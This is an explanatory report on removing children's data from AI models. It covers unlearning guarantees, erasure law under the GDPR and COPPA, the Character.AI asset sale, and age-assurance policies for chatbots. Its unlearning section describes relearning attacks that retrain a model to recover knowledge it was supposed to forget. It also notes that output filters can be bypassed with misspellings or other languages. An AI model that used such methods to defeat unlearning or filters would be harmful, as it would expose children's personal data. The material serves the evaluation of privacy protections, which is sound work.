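*Making AI Forget You* (2019) gives an exact definition of success, with retraining as the standard. Training involves chance, so retraining without the girl's photo could produce many slightly different models. An unlearning method counts as a "δ-deletion" if, for any group *G* of possible models:

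P(the unlearned model is in *G*) ≤ (1/δ) × P(a retrained model is in *G*)

If δ is 1, unlearning and retraining produce each model with the same probability. If δ is 0.5, unlearning is at most twice as likely as retraining to produce any given model. Examining the finished model could then at most double someone's estimate of the odds that it came from unlearning, and so had once been trained on her photo.

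Researchers have proved such guarantees for fairly simple models. The algorithm in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, for example, needs storage that grows with the square of the number of weights. A model with 10,000 weights needs about 100 million stored numbers, which would fit on a phone, but one with a billion weights needs a billion billion. The proof also assumes that the error minimised in training is convex, or shaped like a bowl with one lowest region, which isn't true of neural networks.

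Developers of large models therefore mostly have to use methods that don't guarantee removal, then test whether they worked. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that this makes strong tests essential.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

A "relearning attack" briefly trains an unlearned model on some of what it was supposed to forget, then checks whether the rest returns. If it does, the unlearning method probably hid the knowledge instead of erasing it.

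*Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested whether unlearned facts can return, using a three-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The researchers made the model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 10% or 30% of them, and asked about the others. Much of the forgotten knowledge came back. In most of the unlearned models, it also came back after harmless further training. Companies routinely train their models further, so they could accidentally bring back a child's data.

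*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) measures the effect of a deliberate attack on unlearning, using a test of harmful knowledge on which guessing scores about 35%. Most unlearning methods brought the model's score below 40%. After one round of the attack, which trains the model on similar but different material, the score was usually above 45%, and after five rounds it was around 50%. The paper's own method kept the score below 40% throughout.

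*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes the experiment closest to the birthday photo case, using a model that handles both images and text. After unlearning, the model answered 29.3% of questions about the forgotten images correctly. Retraining it on a fifth of those images raised this only to 30.6%, though retraining on more of them brought back more knowledge.

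These two successes show that forgotten knowledge doesn't always come back. But in both cases the inventors tested their own method, and another attack might recover more. The experiments also removed whole groups of facts or images, so they are weak evidence of how well a developer could remove one child's photo from a model trained on billions.

### Why nobody can prove that it's gone

The obvious way to prove that unlearning worked would be to compare the resulting model with one retrained without the photo, but unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining.

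Testers often use a membership inference attack instead, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular example was in its training data. Models tend to be slightly more accurate or confident on examples they were trained on. If an attacker can't distinguish the girl's photo from photos that weren't in the training data, that is some evidence that the removal worked, but a better attacker might succeed.

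*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) explains that relearning attacks can mislead testers by missing knowledge a model still has or by teaching it something new. The attacks tend to need fewer examples when the new training data have the same format as the data used for unlearning, so a tester who guesses the wrong format may wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. If a tester trains a model on the girl's name and town, and the model then names the town, the tester can't tell whether the model had retained that information or learned it during the test.

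Unlearning can also remove too much. A model made to forget a boy called Jack at a preschool in Perth might get worse at answering questions about other Jacks or other preschools. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* warns that average scores on the retained data can hide such local damage.

Most of these tests require the model's weights or its training data, so parents can't run them on a commercial model and have to trust the company or an outside auditor.

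### Blocking the output, and models out of reach

An output filter checks what goes into a model or comes out of it, without changing the model's weights. A chatbot company could block answers that contain both the girl's full name and her town, and an image company could compare each new picture with digital fingerprints of photos it has agreed to block.

Filters are cheap, and a company can switch one on the same day. If the parents' main fear is that a chatbot will tell strangers where their daughter lives, a filter is probably the most useful thing the company can do for them. But a misspelling or a request in another language may get past it, and Human Rights Watch points out that people have repeatedly broken such safeguards. A filter that blocks a name also affects everyone else with that name. The company must also keep a list of the children it is protecting, which would be harmful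 if it leaked.

If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who runs the model can remove the filter. People also train published models further or merge them with others, and the new models may retain what the original memorised. The developer can't recall any of these models. If it publishes new weights after unlearning the photo, the change helps only people who switch to the new version, and further training might undo the unlearning.

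### What European law lets her ask for

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain situations. These include when they withdraw consent, when the company has used the data unlawfully, and when they object to a use based on legitimate interests and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The company normally has a month to respond.

One of the grounds covers data that a company collected in connection with an online service offered directly to a child. According to the law's preamble, someone who consented as a child may not have fully understood the risks, and can still use the right as an adult. A 25-year-old could therefore ask a chatbot company to delete what she wrote at 14, without having to show that the company broke the law.

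This ground is a poor fit for the 14-year-old's class photo, because her school put it online and no online service collected it from her. She would instead have to object to the developer's use of the photo or argue that the use was unlawful. There are also exceptions for freedom of expression and for research that deletion would seriously impair, though removing one photo from billions seems unlikely to do that.

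Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't specify how thoroughly companies must delete data, as *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out. French regulators fined the retailer Brico Privé €500,000 because it deactivated people's accounts but kept their data. Swedish regulators fined Google €7 million for going too far, because it told websites when someone had asked for their pages to be removed from search results. Neither case involved a trained model, so they don't settle whether a company that deletes a photo must also change or delete a model trained on it.

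### Whether a model is personal data

The right to erasure can apply to a model's weights if they contain personal data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and the girl can make requests only about the training data and anything the model produces about her.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board took a different view that December, in the same opinion that dealt with lawful training. It said a model is anonymous only if the chance of someone obtaining personal training data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this for each model, considering every means that people are reasonably likely to use.

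The board's approach fits the evidence better, because researchers have extracted some training examples from models but not most of them. It also expects companies to document why a model is anonymous, so the girl doesn't have to extract her own photo to have a case. But a company's documents will rely on the kinds of tests described above, which can't prove that no personal data remains in the model.

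A regulator can go further if a company used data unlawfully. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) notes that the board lists deleting the model itself as a possible remedy.

### What American regulators have ordered companies to delete

American regulators have ordered a company to destroy models built with children's data. In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that Kurbo's sign-up process encouraged children under 13 to claim to be older. Hundreds of users who later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13 could still use the app. According to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, no earlier COPPA case had ended with an order to delete algorithms.

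The 2023 settlement over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, was much larger but did not require Amazon to delete or change its models. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. The FTC alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, the company deleted the audio but kept written transcripts that it could use to develop products.

| | WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Amazon Alexa, 2023 |
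|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $1.5 million | $25 million |
| Data to delete | Data on under-13s collected without proper notice and consent, unless a parent later agreed to let the company keep them | Child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent wants to keep them, and any child's data that a parent asks Amazon to delete |
| Existing models | Destroy any models or algorithms built with the data | No order to destroy them |
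| Future use | Delete new data on under-13s within a year of the child's last use | No using data to create or improve products after a request to delete them |

It is unclear what WW destroyed under the Kurbo order, which may have been less drastic than it sounds. The FTC's announcement doesn't identify any particular algorithm. A weight-loss app from that period may have had only simple ones, which the company could have rebuilt easily from data it held lawfully.

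The FTC noted that children's speech differs markedly from adults', which made the recordings valuable to Amazon for training Alexa. The U.S. Department of Justice's settlement announcement, *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, quotes the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau as saying that COPPA doesn't let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". Yet the published settlement terms didn't require Amazon to undo any training Alexa had already received from recordings the company should have deleted. Amazon described the change to inactive profiles as "a small modification", VentureBeat reported.

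A proposed 2025 settlement also requires a maker of toy robots to delete data it collected in violation of COPPA, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). A software component in the toy's app had allegedly collected children's locations without their parents' consent.

*Position* (2026) argues that deleting only the source files encourages companies to break the rules. If a company can keep a model after paying a penalty smaller than the licence fee, using the data unlawfully makes business sense. The argument is sound, but if hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, destroying it over a tiny part of its training data would mostly hurt people who did nothing wrong. For a large model, a regulator could instead require the company to retire it by a set date and leave the data out of its successor.

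### The sale of Character.AI's models

This problem is now before a bankruptcy court in Delaware. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, including its models and users' chats. The platform has more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. The states warned that the buyer wouldn't have to honour users' requests to delete their data (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026).

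On 2 December, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder, with an offer of more than $32 million. Character.AI promised not to transfer under-18s' accounts or data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This meets a large part of the states' objection, but Character.AI didn't say whether it would delete the data it holds back. And a 15-year-old who signed up as 19 may count as an adult, in which case her chats would go to the buyer.

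The sale includes Character.AI's models, which the company has said it trains on users' interactions. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that it used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve them. The states asked the court to exclude both sensitive data and the models trained on them. Excluding the models may be practical, because Jones reports that the company told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from. If those records are good, the court could exclude only the models trained on minors' chats, although that would leave little to sell if every current model was trained on them.

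The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete it around the end of the month.

### What a parent can get today

The table shows what the six-year-old's parents can realistically expect. The row on chats applies if she has also used a chatbot or voice assistant.

| Where the data are | What to do | What they can expect |
|---|---|---|
| The web page | Ask whoever posted the photo to delete it | Usually successful if a relative or school posted it |
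| The dataset's index | Send the makers the photo's address and caption, and ask them to delete the row | Possible, as LAION showed, but it may take months |
| Downloaded copies | In Europe, send an erasure request to each developer known to have one | Little, because most developers with copies are unknown |
| Her own chats or recordings | Delete them in the settings, or ask the company to, citing COPPA in the US if she is under 13 or Article 17 in Europe | Deletion of the stored data, and often no further training on them |
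| A model's weights | Ask the company to leave her data out of its next model; in Europe, complain to a regulator if it refuses | Perhaps a promise about the next model, but no proof of removal from the current one |
| Models built from it | Ask the developer of each one | Almost nothing if the original weights are public |
| Outputs | Report the exact prompt and output, and ask for a filter | Often a quick block, which someone may get round |

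Before the aunt deletes her post, the parents should save the exact web address of the image file and the text around the image. Without the address, the dataset's makers may not be able to find the right row.

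## Should services check everyone, or protect everyone as if they were minors?

Nobody can reliably remove a minor's chats from a trained model, and a company can't take back a harmful conversation either. It therefore has to decide in advance which mistakes about age it would rather make. The rules now in force or under discussion amount to five policies:

- **Defaults for everyone:** every user gets the minors' version until she proves that she is an adult. New York and California will require something like this of companies that haven't checked ages.
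- **Inference with appeal:** the service guesses who is a minor, and an adult whom it gets wrong can prove her age. ChatGPT works this way.
- **Proof for risky features:** anyone can use the service, but only a proven adult gets, say, sexual role-play. Australia's industry codes come close to this.
- **Proof from every user:** the GUARD Act would demand this of companion chatbots, and would then ban the minors.
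- **Exclusion:** minors can't have an account at all, which is Anthropic's rule.

In *Age Assurance Rules*, a guide for regulators, Winecoff and Cooper (2026) argue that no policy should aim to keep out every minor. Getting close to that goal would take more sensitive data, repeated checks or locked-down devices. They would judge a rule by how much harm it prevents.

### What each policy costs in a million accounts

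The service from the earlier example has 1,000,000 accounts, 80,000 of them belonging to minors. Its age-prediction system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. We assume for now that proof of age never fails and that one adult in ten wants the risky features.

| Policy | Minors left with the adult version | Adults who must prove their age or go without something | Minors shut out |
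|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults for everyone | 0 | 920,000 | 0 |
| Inference with appeal | 8,000 | 46,000 | 0 |
| Proof for risky features | 0 for those features, 80,000 for the rest | 92,000 | 0 |
| Proof from every user | 0 | 920,000 | 0, if there is a minors' version |
| Exclusion, using inference | 8,000 | 46,000 | 72,000 |

Requiring every user to prove their age protects no more minors than giving everyone a minor's protections by default, and it is harder on adults. With default protections, a woman who only wants a recipe can skip the age check and use a more restricted chatbot, whereas a universal requirement makes her take the check or leave. The service also has to check the 80,000 minors, which brings the total to a million checks. Universal proof makes sense mainly for a service that has nothing suitable to offer minors, such as a pornographic chatbot.

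Real checks make mistakes. In NIST's tests with a buffer age of 25, Idemia's face-estimation algorithm wrongly passed 0.3% of minors and sent 14% of adults to a second check. If all million users took that check, about 240 minors would get through and about 129,000 adults would have to show a document or something similar. More adults would need this second check on a service whose adult users are mostly young.

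### When defaults beat inference

The choice between defaults and inference depends on how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. Let *h* be the harm to a minor who gets the adult version. Let *k* be the cost to an adult of the check or the restrictions, whichever she minds less. For this service:

cost of inference = 8,000*h* + 46,000*k*

cost of defaults for everyone = 920,000*k*

Defaults are better if 8,000*h* is more than 874,000*k*, which means that leaving one minor on the adult version (*h*) has to be worse than inconveniencing about 109 adults (*k* each). Most people would readily inconvenience 109 adults to keep one 13-year-old out of sexual role-play, but hardly anyone would do it to keep one away from a chatbot that is slightly too complimentary.

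The trade changes a lot with the share of minors:

| Share of users who are minors | Minors whom inference misses | Extra adults whom defaults affect | Adults per missed minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (an accounting tool, perhaps) | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941 |
| 8% | 8,000 | 874,000 | 109 |
| 50% (a homework app) | 50,000 | 475,000 | 9.5 |

It also depends on how accurately the system infers age. In Common Sense Media's test, none of the adult-registered accounts moved to the teenage version after a week of middle-school conversation, so a real system may miss far more than 10% of minors on new accounts. If the system missed half of them, the 109 would fall to about 22.

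A more private check lowers *k*. If a phone can prove "over 18" and reveal nothing else, the check is almost no burden for anyone who has such a phone, and defaults are better even for fairly mild harms. If the only check is a passport photo sent to a company that could be hacked, inference looks better. But *k* is an average, so it obscures the effect on adults without documents, who can't take the check and would keep the restrictions for good.

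### Different protections need different policies

The harm varies so much between protections that choosing a single policy for a whole chatbot makes little sense.

Some protections have almost no downside for adults. No adult needs a chatbot that encourages suicide, and a desperate 19-year-old needs a crisis line as much as a 17-year-old does. A service can give everyone these protections without knowing anyone's age. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study of chatbots for the state's legislators, lists six principles, the first of which is to protect all users from extreme harms.

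Sexual role-play is different, because many adults want it and minors shouldn't have it. Requiring proof of age only for risky features works well here. In the example, 92,000 adults take an age check and the other 828,000 don't have to.

That policy works less well when the risk doesn't come from a particular feature. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out that pornography laws assume a site has a stock of material that somebody can classify, whereas a chatbot generates each reply on the spot. A conversation can go from chemistry to self-harm in two messages. It is also hard to say what counts as risky. Ambrose asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation would be "sexual", and whether one about a historical war would be "violent".

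That leaves memory, warmth, opinions and long sessions, which many adults value but which might harm some minors. The evidence of harm is limited, so it seems better here to infer users' ages and make mistakes easy to appeal. New York has instead chosen defaults for everyone.

### Who wants what

Some bereaved parents want the strictest rules. Transformer reports that Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, asked a Senate subcommittee for "proper age verification" to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Common Sense Media told the same hearing that AI companions should be off limits to children below a certain age. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, has circulated a model bill that he believes complies with the First Amendment. He reads the Supreme Court as giving minors narrower speech rights than adults, exercised largely through their parents.

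Privacy and speech advocates oppose mandatory age checks. Joe Mullin of EFF told Transformer that the solution is a national privacy law or a reformed COPPA, which would begin to protect adults and minors from manipulative targeting. Such a law would limit what companies can do with a 14-year-old's data, but it wouldn't improve how a chatbot responds to her when she is suicidal.

The children's-rights position falls between these two. *Age Verification for Online Platforms* (2026), a policy note for Canada from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, bases this position on 2021 guidance from the UN committee on children's rights. The committee accepts that age checks can be legitimate, but not if they collect too much data, track children, or shut them out of services and information they are entitled to. The Centre wants governments to consult young people and assess each proposal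 against the full range of children's rights before adopting it. This position fits protective defaults better than it fits excluding children, but it doesn't settle how much access children should lose for a given amount of protection.

Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. She opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and legal time limits. Instead she wants phones and computers to offer an optional "child flag" that a parent sets once and that apps with age-restricted content must obey. This policy is by far the least burdensome for adults, because none of them has to prove their age. But if the parents of half the minors in the example set the flag, the other 40,000 would get the adult version, including many of the teenagers whose parents supervise them least.

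Ambrose also defends flattering chatbots on the grounds that people prefer them even when they give bad advice, but that preference seems more like a reason to protect minors from these chatbots.

The trade association for age-check companies proposes checks in high-risk conversations. Its members would profit from this plan, which is a reason for caution, but the Common Sense Media test supports their complaint that inferring users' ages isn't enough on its own.

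Some researchers care more about how a government enforces its policy than which one it picks. Winecoff and Cooper would penalise companies for wrongly refusing adults as well as for wrongly passing minors. Many proposals focus on wrongly passed minors, which makes it safest for a company to refuse anyone whose age is in doubt. Winecoff and Cooper would also limit the duties to services with many users or the greatest risks, partly because small companies are worse at protecting age data. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly warns that smaller chatbot companies might use age data to target advertising, and recommends that outside auditors test age-prediction systems. An exemption based on size alone would be a mistake, since a small companion app can be riskier than a large assistant.

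Surveys of young people have mostly been about social media. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), Australians aged 10 to 15 said the right age to have an account was 13.6 on average, while their parents said 15.2 for their own child. eSafety hasn't yet asked the children whether they support the country's ban for under-16s. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says that, in research, teenagers are more ambivalent about age checks than their parents, partly because they worry about face scans and identity documents. Young people don't seem to reject age limits altogether, but many would set the limit at an age they have already reached.

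### Do restrictions push minors towards worse products?

Opponents of strict rules argue that minors who lose access to a chatbot will move to one with weaker protections. Tech Policy Press mentions offshore services that regulators can't reach and open models that people run on their own computers with few safeguards.

The best measurements of displacement come from pornography. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans. They compared states where Pornhub had blocked visitors because of an age-check law with states where it hadn't. This is what happened to every 100 hours that people used to spend on the 25 most popular sites:

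- 50 hours were on sites that ignored the laws, so nothing changed
- 30 hours continued on the sites that complied, apparently through VPNs
- 10 hours moved from complying sites to sites that ignored the laws
- 10 hours stopped.

Only 10 of the 50 hours on complying sites moved elsewhere, while 30 stayed. Nearly all of the 10 went to two of the biggest sites, and the study found no meaningful shift to obscure ones. If an hour on the old sites does one unit of harm and an hour on the new ones does *x*, the total harm goes from 50 to 30 + 10*x*. Such a law therefore does more harm than good only if the new sites are more than twice as harmful per hour.

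An offshore chatbot is probably not twice as harmful as ChatGPT for a child who wants help with algebra, but one with no crisis protocol easily could be for a child who is thinking about suicide.

*Age verification and public adaptation* (Lang and colleagues, 2026) found what appear to be larger shifts in Google searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51%, while searches for a site that ignored the laws had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. But these percentages are measured from different starting levels, and searches don't show how long anyone stays on a site.

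The browsing panel included only adults, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about minors and found conflicting results. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, yet computers in households with children showed a bigger drop than those in other households. In Britain, adults' VPN use doubled after age checks began, but the non-profit Internet Matters found no matching rise among children, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy.

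Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s is a more direct test. eSafety surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, along with their parents, shortly before or around the start of the ban and again about three months after it began:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
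| Children who played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The children didn't use AI chatbots significantly more often. Most of the increase was in messaging, which isn't a particularly careless kind of product. But the survey had no comparison group, and the first round overlapped with the start of the summer holidays, so some of the changes may be seasonal. The ban was also barely enforced. Half of the children who still had an account said that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, so the ban had little chance to push many children to other products.

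The rise in unaware parents is more worrying because a child who hides what she does online is less likely to ask for help when something goes wrong. The rise appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

Compliance with the ban also fell, from about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds after four months to about 5% after six, according to *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026). Teenagers said they would stay off the platforms only if at least two out of three of their peers did.

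Chatbots don't depend on friends in the same way, so a teenager gives up little by switching from one to another. A rule that covered only some chatbots would probably push more users to uncovered services than Australia's ban has. But teenagers are also under less pressure from friends to keep using chatbots, so they might be more likely to comply with a well-enforced rule that covered every one.

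Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 could show what happens in practice. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the app, says that signing up with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, minors still get in. Researchers could follow the app's former teenage users to find out how many stayed, switched to another companion, or stopped using companions altogether.

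Displacement is a strong objection to excluding minors, but a weak one to defaults that a teenager barely notices. Governments may also respond to it by restricting the tools people use to get round the rules. A Utah bill treats anyone physically in the state as accessing a website from Utah, even if they use a VPN. Lueks and colleagues fear bans on VPNs and on Tor, a network for browsing anonymously.

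### What exclusion would cost

Excluding minors from chatbots takes away whatever they gain from them, and the best-measured gain is in learning. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 maths classrooms, with 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8, to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons or to continue as usual. After eight weeks, the classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such trials. That would move a pupil in the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

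In another, less encouraging trial in the review, researchers gave some students unrestricted access to AI and others guided access, and everyone took a 15-question exam without AI. Neither group did measurably better or worse than the control group, and the students with AI access attempted fewer practice questions.

Guidance mattered much more in a small trial with 95 undergraduates. Students who used an AI assistant with a structured way of prompting it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides, but students who used the assistant without guidance gained almost nothing.

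A teenager using a chatbot alone at home probably has more in common with the unguided undergraduates than with the classes in Sierra Leone. Barring minors from consumer chatbots would therefore probably reduce learning less than the Sierra Leone result suggests, provided schools could still use AI tutors under their own contracts. A law that also banned those tutors could reduce learning much more.

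In the example, exclusion shuts out 72,000 minors. If 53% of them use the chatbot for schoolwork, as British users do, about 38,000 lose that help. The learning they lose could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full Sierra Leone gain. Some would lose their only mental health support, which is more important. In the survey of English schools, about one student in 480 had found such support only from a chatbot, and the same share of 72,000 is 150 minors.

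Other losses are harder to measure. Researchers write in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) that Character.AI's ban also stopped teenagers' creative and playful experiments. *Australia has already banned social media for under 16s* (Given, 2026) cites a study in which 51% of the young people restricted by the Australian ban reported a significant drop in their access to news.

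A good minors' version of a general assistant could prevent most of the harm that exclusion would, without these losses, so the case for excluding minors is weak. The case is stronger for an app built around romance, and Britain plans to bar under-18s from romantic and sexual chatbots. Whether a service excludes minors or gives them their own version, the 8,000 whom the system misses keep the adult version.

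### A 9-year-old and a 17-year-old

A single age cutoff of 18 gives a 9-year-old and a 17-year-old the same chatbot, although a 17-year-old's judgement is far closer to an adult's than to a 9-year-old's. A 9-year-old needs a parent involved and probably shouldn't have a companion chatbot. A 17-year-old needs straight answers about contraception and could benefit from a chatbot that remembers which exams she is taking.

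A service can have separate age bands for minors without requiring more proof of age. Few people would pretend to be younger to get a more restricted chatbot, so the service can take a user's word that she is a minor, as New York allows, and then ask how old she is. A 14-year-old might say she is 17 and get memory and longer sessions too early. That mistake is fairly mild, and a company could accept it while still requiring proof of adulthood for sexual role-play.

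Parents can set the age on the devices the youngest children use. Ambrose's flag would work better for a 9-year-old with a family tablet than for a 16-year-old who set up her own phone. Winecoff and Cooper also prefer device settings or linked accounts to checking a parent's identity, which would mean collecting documents from the whole family.

A 9-year-old with an unflagged phone could still claim to be 14. Inferring age is a useful second check, but the chatbots in the February 2026 audit often missed a 9-year-old who gave only indirect cues. They nearly always recognised one who stated her age. When a user says she is 9, the service should move her to the youngest band, whatever birth date she typed at sign-up.
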